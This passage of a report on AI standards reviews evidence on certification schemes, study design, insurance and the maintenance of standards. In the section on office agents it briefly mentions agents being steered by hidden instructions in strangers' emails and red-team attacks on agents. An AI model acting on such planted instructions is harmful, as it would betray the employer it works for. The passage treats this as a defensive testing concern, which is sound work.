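A common remedy is to compare changes in incident rates instead of their levels. If incidents fall from 2.0 to 1.5 per 100 companies among those that get certified, and from 3.0 to 2.8 among similar companies that don't, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 0.3 incidents per 100 companies. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without certification. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, a new safety director both fixed the company's AI agent and applied for the certificate.

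### Workplace injuries

The best evidence in favour of a management-system standard comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. It required companies to have certain procedures but set no limit on injuries. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records with official injury data on American workplaces from 1995 to 2016. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that were similarly likely to seek a certificate, and compared the changes in each group.

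The study found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification then reduced the number of cases by a further 20%. LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), a certifier's podcast about an earlier version of the study, reports that each additional injury or illness lowered a workplace's odds of adopting the standard within two years by 21%.

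The injury data came from a survey that US law requires workplaces to answer, so the result doesn't depend on managers' opinions of their own certificates. Ten certifiers supplied records of just over 1,300 certifications, according to LRQA, but the analysis included only about 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*.

The survey also captures only 40% to 70% of injuries, according to an official estimate that David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, cited in testimony to Congress. The true benefit is larger than 20% if certified companies record injuries more carefully than before, and smaller if their managers discourage reports to protect the certificate. The researchers also didn't establish which changes at work prevented the injuries, so a committee can't tell which clauses to copy. Two smaller Spanish studies that LRQA mentions found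 the opposite selection effect, in which companies with worse safety records tended to seek certification.

### Pollution and chemical accidents

ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management, as OHSAS 18001 was for workplace safety. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard has only weak means of monitoring and punishing its users. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a related study by Potoski and Prakash of about 3,700 facilities, found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

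An average like this can hide large differences between certificate holders. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann compared facilities certified to ISO 14001 and found that those that had implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had adopted it largely for show, which researchers call symbolic adoption.

Responsible Care, an American chemical industry programme, is the best-documented case of a standard with disappointing results. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged chemical companies' reputation. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices but chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox assessed the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

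King and Lenox compared emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign of a benefit. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look successful, because the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by almost half.

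That last comparison was weak because few firms joined or left during the period. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) therefore looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. In an earlier draft, they give the example of a company that may join because of regulatory pressure on its plant in New Jersey, and so also enrols its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any difference there is more likely to come from membership. Using data on 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel almost four years of the industry's average progress.

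The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched similar plants. Both methods suggest a benefit, but the estimates differ so much that it would be unwise to rely on any single one.

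The contrast may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A programme that shares good practice may be enough when companies already want the result.

### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to AI security. It requires five basic controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The basic certificate relies on a verified self-assessment, and Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing, according to DSIT, the British technology ministry.

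In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that "we can now prove" the scheme works. The figure doesn't prove that, because a company that applies for a security certificate probably also trains its staff and keeps better backups. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, and such a small group of volunteers is unlikely to resemble the rest.

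CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) says that an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims came from comparing certified organisations with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. That comparison controls for insurance cover but not for how careful the organisations were. CyberSmart also reports that 80% of respondents to the government's survey agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common attack, but this measures their confidence in the certificate.

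Results are more informative when a standard is compulsory, because they depend less on which firms choose to adopt it. St James's Place, a wealth manager, made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for its partner firms and reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. However, the company measured its own success, IASME runs the scheme, and other security improvements may have happened at the same time. The controls are sensible and may well prevent attacks, but none of these figures shows how many.

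### What the effective schemes have in common

Outside audits may not explain why OHSAS 18001 and ISO 14001 had better results than Responsible Care. Both standards involve outside auditors, whereas Responsible Care relied on self-assessment during the years in which its members did badly on pollution. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

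An audit may therefore help only if the auditor can discover poor performance and someone will act on it. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", and point to nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry's safety institute. A regulator also monitored the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's study of emissions. Employers in the OHSAS study had a different incentive, since they bear part of the cost when their workers get hurt.

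These schemes should worry anyone writing a standard for triage, though they are too few to establish a general rule. The supplier of a triage model doesn't suffer when the model misses a critical patient, and the hospital may never find out. A quality management standard alone would leave that supplier in much the same position as a chemical company whose pollution harms its neighbours.

### How to test an AI standard

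All of this evidence comes from other fields. ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023, so researchers have far less data on it than the two decades of injury data used in the OHSAS study. Narayanan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that NIST support testbeds to monitor whether AI standards work. Committees can also make later studies easier by requiring certifiers to publish the product version, the date of each certificate and the date of any withdrawal. The OHSAS researchers had to negotiate data-sharing agreements with certifiers to get similar information.

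The most convincing design is to introduce the standard in stages, in random order. A large insurer could require a randomly chosen half of its customers to meet a standard for office agents in January and the other half a year later. Because the choice is random, careful companies would be in both groups. The delay is easy to defend if there aren't enough auditors to assess everyone at once.

Buyers and governments have already run randomized trials of safety enforcement. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with 29 clothing companies that enforced a rule on safety committees at randomly chosen factories among 84 suppliers in Bangladesh. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* covers a federal inspection programme in the United States.

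Thousands of companies may use the same AI agent, which complicates the comparison. If the supplier fixes the model for customers in the first group, it will probably send the update to everyone. Incidents then become less frequent in both groups, and the standard appears to have had no effect. The insurer could avoid this by drawing lots only for requirements that employers control, such as payment caps and permissions. To test requirements for the model, researchers would have to draw lots among suppliers, and there may be too few of them.

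### Measuring the harm

A good standard can increase the number of incidents reported even as it reduces the number that occur. In an invented example, companies have 100 incidents a year and report 30 of them. A new standard cuts incidents to 80 but leads companies to report 48 of them. Reported incidents rise by 60%, although actual incidents fall by 20%. Researchers therefore need at least one measure whose collection the standard doesn't affect, such as bank records of mistaken payments or a random sample of patients whose outcomes doctors review.

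Near misses, such as a forged invoice that an employee stops just before payment, are more common than losses and so provide more data. But reporting habits distort near-miss counts more than they distort loss counts, because nobody has to explain a near miss.

Hidden re-tests avoid the reporting problem. A laboratory poses as an ordinary customer, buys certified and uncertified agents, and gives them new tasks. This shows whether certified agents behave better and whether they still meet the limit months after the audit. It doesn't show whether better behaviour in the test leads to fewer losses in actual use, so some of the tested agents should also be in the incident study.

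Insurance claims are useful evidence of harm because an insurer has investigated and paid each one. But they omit losses below the excess (the part the customer pays), harm to people who never complain, and anything the policy excludes.

All these measures require a large enough study. Suppose a share p₁ of systems has an incident each year without the standard and a share p₂ with it. The number of systems needed in each group is about:

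n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance (a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the stated difference if it is real).

| Yearly rate without the standard | Yearly rate with it | Systems needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (near misses) | 10% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
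| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 0.01% (disasters) | 0.005% | 471,000 |

The third row assumes a 20% reduction, the same as in the OHSAS study. A reduction of that size could make a standard well worth having, but a study would need more than 34,000 systems to show it.

Symbolic adoption makes a reduction in harm harder to detect. If the standard halves a 2% incident rate but half the companies adopt it only on paper, the group's average rate falls only to 1.5%, and the study needs about 10,800 systems in each group instead of 2,300. The formula assumes that incidents are independent, so it understates the number needed when many companies rely on the same model.

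Cyber Essentials shows that a popular scheme can reach such numbers. In the year to June 2025, certifiers issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates, according to the UK government. The government also funded certification for 311 small and vulnerable organisations, IASME reports. If more had applied than it could fund, a lottery for the places would have created a fair comparison group. With 311 organisations in each group, researchers could detect a fall in the incident rate from 20% to 10%, but not from 2% to 1%.

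### Whether insurers can do the job

Insurers already collect information about losses and have money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using that information to improve AI standards. When deciding whether to cover an AI agent, an insurer would consider which standards the agent's user or developer had passed an audit against, and might refuse cover without such an audit. Insurers would pool their incident data and could require a technical investigation before settling a major claim. Standards bodies would then revise their standards based on what went wrong.

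One good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled malpractice data into medical guidance that helped to reduce deaths sharply. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they would benefit from a larger market. But the incentive they describe is real, because an insurer that gives a discount for a worthless certificate will lose money if certified customers claim as often as everyone else.

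That incentive gives insurers a reason to test whether a certificate predicts losses, but not whether the standard prevents them. If the companies that get certified were already careful, the discount is profitable even when the standard has no effect, as in the example of the 1,000 companies. To find out whether the standard prevents losses, an insurer has to choose at random which companies adopt it, or at least study companies that adopted it because a customer forced them to. Investigating individual claims also helps, because it can show whether a required control failed, was missing or had nothing to do with the loss.

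AI also changes faster than insurance claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months, so past losses may be of little use in predicting losses from the agents now on sale. They suggest that insurers use performance tests in place of some of the missing loss data. This is reasonable for setting a price, but someone still has to check the test scores against later claims.

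The insurance claims record is almost useless for judging whether a standard reduces the risk of rare disasters. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and a standard would cut it to 0.5%, the chance of a decade with no catastrophe is 90% without the standard and 95% with it, so such a decade is almost no evidence that the standard works. Pooling policies doesn't solve this if their losses share a cause. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce thousands of claims at once after years with none.

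They accept that ordinary insurance can't cover the most extreme risks, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. They suggest covering these through a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. Such arrangements can pay for damage, but they don't provide the missing claims record.

Insurers are best placed to judge standards for frequent, insurable losses, such as payments that an AI agent doing office work sends to the wrong account. For catastrophes, researchers have to study the events that would precede them. They could hire teams to try to steal model weights from certified and uncertified developers, and compare how often each group stops them. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Such evidence can expose a required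 safeguard as ineffective before anyone has to depend on it, but it can't show that a standard has halved the risk of a catastrophe.

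## Adapting a standard to a new use and keeping it current

A standard can reduce harm from the products and dangers its committee knew about, but a company may want to apply it to a product the committee never considered, or the technology may change after publication. Someone then has to work out which clauses still make sense.

### Carrying a standard to a new use

A committee that wants to reuse a standard or profile for another application can work in six steps:

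1. Compare the operating conditions of the old and new uses.
2. Redo the hazard and threat analysis from the beginning, without consulting the old clauses.
3. Keep, change or drop each old clause, with a written reason, and add clauses for dangers the old text doesn't cover.
4. Set every threshold again.
5. Try the draft with real developers and assessors.
6. Publish the profile with its reasons, a version number and the date of the next review.

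Suppose a committee wants to turn the triage profile into a profile for office agents. All the figures in this example are invented.

Differences in operating conditions affect almost every clause. A nurse checks each of the triage model's ratings, but an employee doesn't watch each step the agent takes. The triage model reads a form that a nurse filled in, while the agent reads whatever strangers send. The triage profile also assumes that 5% to 20% of arrivals are critical, but the committee can't state a similar range for hostile emails because attackers decide how many to send.

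The new hazard analysis finds that the agent, like the triage system, may go ahead when information is missing. It also finds that a stranger can steer the agent with hidden instructions, which the triage clauses on missing or mistyped entries don't cover. The committee then goes through the old text.

| Clause in the triage profile | Decision | Clause for the office agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
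| Those who decide the right answer have not seen the system's answer | Keep | The same | People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen |
| The model rates fewer than 15% of non-critical patients as urgent | New number | The agent interrupts the employee needlessly in fewer than 0.5% of ordinary tasks | At 200 tasks a day, 15% would mean 30 interruptions |
| The model copes with a vital sign in the wrong unit | Change | The agent copes with an invoice that doesn't name its currency | Both systems can misread a quantity |
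| The limit on misses applies to each age group | Drop | None | The agent has no patients |
| None | Add | Hired testers attack the agent by email | Strangers can write to the agent |

The limit for each age group doesn't apply in an office, but the committee should find out why it was included before deleting it. It stopped a good average from hiding missed patients over 80. The agent's average can hide payment errors in the same way. If the agent gets 15 of 50 payments wrong and handles 950 messages perfectly, its overall error rate is only 1.5%. The new profile therefore needs separate limits for payments, messages and deletions.

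The old 2% limit on misses is too high for payments. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a month would get 20 of them wrong at that rate. With a cap of €500 on each, the company could lose €10,000 a month. If it is willing to risk only €500 a month, the limit has to be 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, a laboratory needs 2,995 test payments without an error. A hospital could need more than a year and a half to find that many critical patients, but a laboratory can generate the invoices, provided it then shows that they resemble real ones.

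A pilot shows whether other people can use the draft. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a pilot of a standard for an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and datasets that went into a system. In early drafts, the drafters tried to record every conceivable detail, and practitioners objected. The drafters concluded that they should put adoption ahead of completeness and favour fields that software can fill in automatically. During the pilot, an outside working group also pointed out that auditors need to know which standards a model or dataset already meets, so the drafters added a field for that.

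For the agent profile, the committee could ask two suppliers to apply the draft and two assessors to judge each product separately. If the assessors reach different verdicts, the committee should rewrite the clause they disagreed on. A tight schedule is little reason to skip this step, because under the procedural rules of ISO/IEC (2026), time spent on testing between laboratories doesn't count towards a project's deadline.

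If the committee drops or replaces most of the old profile's clauses, it should start again from the general standard. Building on the old profile would add little and would carry over whatever it overlooked.

### How far technology outruns the review cycle

Tamponi and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks can become obsolete within months. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling every four months. If that pace continues, a committee that starts work when agents can handle one-hour tasks will face agents that can handle 64-hour tasks two years later.

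A committee must review the first edition of an ISO/IEC standard within five years. If it then confirms the text, up to 12 more years may pass before the next review. Before publication, a project has 36 months to reach its final approval stage or ISO and IEC cancel it, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. A committee that chooses a test at the start of 2027 could therefore publish it in 2030 and leave it unreviewed until 2035 without breaking a rule.

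These are upper limits, and a committee may start a revision whenever it sees the need, but the revision goes through drafting and voting again.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. For a safety test, this can be a good result. If every agent on the market sends contracts to the right Anna, the standard has achieved its aim, and the committee should keep the test to catch new agents that fail it. Saturation is a problem if models have memorised the answers, or if the standard uses the score to decide which systems need extra safeguards. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 90%, and only one model does so when the committee writes the rule. Once every model scores above 95%, the rule covers them all and no longer identifies the most dangerous.

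### Keeping a standard current

A committee can prepare for change while it is still writing the first edition:

1. Put stable duties in the main text, and put tests, attacks and thresholds in parts that someone can revise faster.
2. Decide for each reference to another document whether it is dated or undated.
3. Name the events that force a review.
4. Set a transition period for each kind of change.

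The main text of the agent profile might require the supplier to test the complete agent against a named attacker before every release. That requirement should stay valid for years, though the specific attacks used in the tests may be out of date within months.

Moving the attacks to an annex doesn't by itself make them easier to update. Under the ISO/IEC rules, an amendment passes through the same stages as a full revision, although members can comment only on the part that changes. A third amendment requires a new edition. The quicker procedures can't be used for these updates either. A committee may issue a correction only for an error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, not to update old information. If nurses start dictating their notes, an annex on typing errors is outdated but not wrong, so the committee can't correct it. A group that accepts a request for clarification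 must answer within four weeks, but its answer can't change a requirement.

Committees that expect frequent changes are better off asking for a maintenance agency, a body with authority to update certain parts of the standard, or keeping the standard as a database. They need to request an agency early, because ISO and IEC's management decides before publication whether to approve one and what it may change.

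The committee should limit that authority. A reasonable rule would let the agency add attacks and tighten thresholds on its own, but require a full vote to remove a test or relax a threshold. Otherwise suppliers could persuade a small group to grant concessions that the committee had refused.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues for writing standards in modules with version numbers, like software. A module on measuring bias could then change without affecting the module on where data comes from. This works as long as the modules don't depend on each other. If a new bias module required results by age group but the data module didn't require anyone to record ages, a supplier could follow the data module and still lack the information needed to comply with the bias module. Someone has to test the modules together before each release, as software developers do.

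The choice between dated and undated references affects who controls a standard's text. Under the ISO/IEC rule, a dated reference means only the edition cited, while an undated one means the latest edition with its amendments. Suppose a standard refers to a benchmark whose owner later corrects faulty problems. A dated reference would keep laboratories using the faulty problems until the committee updated the reference. An undated reference would switch them to the corrected set at once, but suppliers' scores could change without any committee member having read the new problems.

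Dated references are safer for anything that decides whether a product passes. Undated ones suit background material, such as a list of known attacks that the supplier must consider in its threat analysis. Undated references are rarely suitable in the requirements of a harmonised European standard, because the Commission assesses a fixed text. If part of that text could change after the assessment, the presumption of conformity would extend to material the Commission had never reviewed.

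Events are better than dates as triggers for a review, provided that outsiders can tell whether they have happened. For the agent profile, the committee could agree to meet within 60 days if:

- nine out of ten products pass a test at the first attempt
- a published attack succeeds against most certified agents
- a certified agent causes a serious loss while working within its stated operating conditions
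- two laboratories repeatedly give the same product different verdicts.

Until the committee acts, suppliers need to know what to do about a danger the text doesn't mention. Gekker and colleagues recommend that security standards explain how to make such decisions based on risk, instead of relying on a rigid checklist. An agent profile could require the supplier to assess each newly published attack within a week and restrict the agent's permissions if the attack works.

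A transition period gives companies time to adopt a new edition of a standard. Companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 on information security had three years, until the end of October 2025, to move to its 2022 edition. Three years is far too long to wait for a defence against a known attack. Suppose 1,000 companies use the old version of an agent until the deadline, and each has a 0.1% chance every week of a loss from the attack. About 51 of them would suffer a loss during a one-year transition, compared with about four during a four-week transition. The committee could allow four weeks for urgent security changes and a year for changes to records and training.

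### Three faster sources of updates

Tamponi and colleagues propose that the European standards organisations maintain an open repository to supplement the formal standards. It would link good methods and their limitations to the risks they address, and indicate which benchmarks suit which kinds of high-risk system. It would also cover regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where suppliers can test systems under an authority's supervision. Providers could add new methods and report their experience with existing ones. These contributions would remain informative until the standards organisations updated the official text, but the organisations could use them to see which parts needed work.

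A supplier could learn within weeks that a robustness test fails on dictated notes, instead of waiting for a new edition. There is also demand for something similar in security, where the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked an open, curated hub of tools, guidance and teaching material as the most cost-effective of the priorities they considered.

One legal weakness of the proposal is that a method that is only informative gives no presumption of conformity, so a cautious supplier may keep using the outdated official test even when the repository offers a better one. Providers also have a reason to recommend tests that their own products pass and keep quiet about those they fail. Someone must also keep the entries up to date, and Tamponi and colleagues note that the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which they suggest as a reference, is not current.

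The standards organisations could reduce these problems by having an independent laboratory test each method before they recommend it, accepting anonymous reports of failures, and removing entries that nobody has confirmed for a year. The repository would then be a good place to find methods, but it still shouldn't be used to set pass marks, because the companies that have to meet them would supply much of its content.

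Privately owned standards can change faster and still bind those who adopt them. Trout and colleagues argue that a standard for AI must either change as fast as the technology or remain abstract, for example by asking for the "state of the art", which gives auditors little to check against. They compare ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC will probably revise about every five years, with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that its owner revises every quarter. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against invented answers, such as filters that check whether an answer's sources support it, and certified agents must pass tests by an outside party. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't need revision when better filters appear because it doesn't mention invented answers or require filters against them.

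Three of the report's authors, including Trout, work for the company that owns AIUC-1. They disclose this and list the standard's drawbacks, describing it as more rigid and burdensome than ISO/IEC 42001 and "something of a moving target".

Community lists, which volunteers update every year or so, are the cheapest source of information on new risks. OWASP's list of the ten main risks in language-model applications first appeared in 2023. The 2025 edition added leaks of a system's hidden instructions and stopped listing model theft separately, while prompt injection stayed in first place. Such a list helps a supplier check its threat model for omissions, but it can't replace a test clause because it doesn't set a measurement or a threshold. Volunteer participation can also be irregular. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* reports that this often left critical tasks unfinished during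 the drafting of the AI bill of materials.

### What constant change costs

Every new edition of a standard creates work for companies that already comply with the old one. BSI advises them to compare their practice with the final draft, train their staff and plan the transition. BSI sells training and certification, so it has an interest in presenting this work as necessary, but a company that ignores a new edition will eventually lose its certificate.

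If a standard changes every quarter, a three-year certificate spans 12 editions. If each old edition remains valid for a year after a new one replaces it, five editions are in force at any time. A buyer comparing two certified agents would have to find out which edition each one met and what had changed between those editions.

Letting a certificate lapse during the transition to a new edition of a standard can cost more than the audit. Trout and colleagues report that a lapsed or misrepresented ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can lead to a dispute over whether a cyber insurance policy pays. An employer could face the same dispute if its certificate lapses at the deadline for a new edition and its AI agent sends money to a criminal a week later. Insurance contracts should therefore specify which edition applies and what happens during a transition.

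Courts face a similar problem. Suppose a supplier met the March edition, a new one came out in April, and a customer lost money in May. The customer will argue that the April edition shows what reasonable care required, and the supplier will reply that nobody could have adopted it in a month. Writing a standard into law settles such arguments, but Trout and colleagues warn that legislators may lock in a standard that is premature or slow to change. If the law instead refers to the latest edition, the standard's owner can change the law every quarter.

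It is sensible to introduce a standard before making it compulsory, as happened in electrical safety. Underwriters Laboratories studied devices that cut the power when a dangerous arc forms in a circuit, and introduced a standard for them in late 1996. The US National Electrical Code began to require the devices in 1999, so manufacturers had more than two years to use the standard before it started to become compulsory.

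Fast updates also give power to whoever has the staff to write them. A small supplier or a patients' group may be able to comment on one draft every three years, but not on four a year. Slow committees carry a similar danger, because companies will follow the largest AI platforms' practices if no agreed standard exists. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) gives this as a reason to speed up formal standards, but adds that fast work earns trust only if it is transparent, repeatedly tested, and visibly adopted by regulators and markets. If a standard's owner publishes the reasons and test results behind each change, outsiders can at least see whom the change helps.

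For most AI standards, a yearly edition with an emergency procedure for serious attacks is probably a better compromise than quarterly changes. Companies can plan for it, and it leaves time for a pilot.

### When to re-assess a certified system

The certified system may also change while the standard stays the same. Bisconti and Galisai point out that repeating every test after every change can cost too much. They want standards to separate what a provider can monitor continuously, what it must test periodically, and which changes require formal re-assessment because they affect the system's purpose, risks or performance. For the office agent, the supplier could continuously monitor how often employees undo an action and run a set of secret tasks every quarter. The table covers events that should lead to more than these routine checks.

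| Event | What may have changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version | Any part of the agent's behaviour | The task tests and the attack test |
| A new tool | What the agent can do by combining tools | The permission check, and tests of the new tool with each existing one |
| New users | The inputs and the consequences of errors | The comparison of operating conditions, then the tests it affects |
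| An incident | Confidence in the original assessment | An investigation, then the tests that should have caught the fault |

Adding a tool to an agent can matter more than changing its model, because the agent can combine the new tool with each one it already has. A tool that reads confidential files may be harmless until the supplier adds one that posts to a website. An agent with five tools has ten possible pairs of tools, and a sixth tool adds five more.

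A change in users is the easiest change to overlook, because the software stays the same. If the company's Polish office starts using an agent that the laboratory tested only in English, the certificate doesn't cover that use. If the personnel department starts using it to sort job applications, the agent also falls into a high-risk legal category.

After an incident, the certifier should first find out whether the agent was working within its stated operating conditions. If it was, and the tests covered that situation, the agent may have changed since the assessment, the test may be unrealistic, or the incident may be one of the rare errors the standard permits. The certifier should suspend the certificate if it can't rule out the first two explanations within a few days. If the tests didn't cover the situation, other certified agents probably share the weakness, so both the committee and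 the supplier need to know.

A rule for re-assessment should depend on facts that an auditor can check, such as a different model version in the logs. People may disagree about what counts as a "significant change". However, a strict rule requires the same re-assessment for a trivial update as for a major one. A supplier that changes its model every month would spend €146,400 a year on attack tests, at the €12,200 per test in the earlier example.

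A change control plan agreed in advance, like those for medical devices, can reduce that cost. The supplier might run automated tests after each update and the full attack test twice a year. After an update, the agent could need approval for any payment over €50 until the next full test. A supplier that wants the higher limit back sooner can pay to run the full test early.
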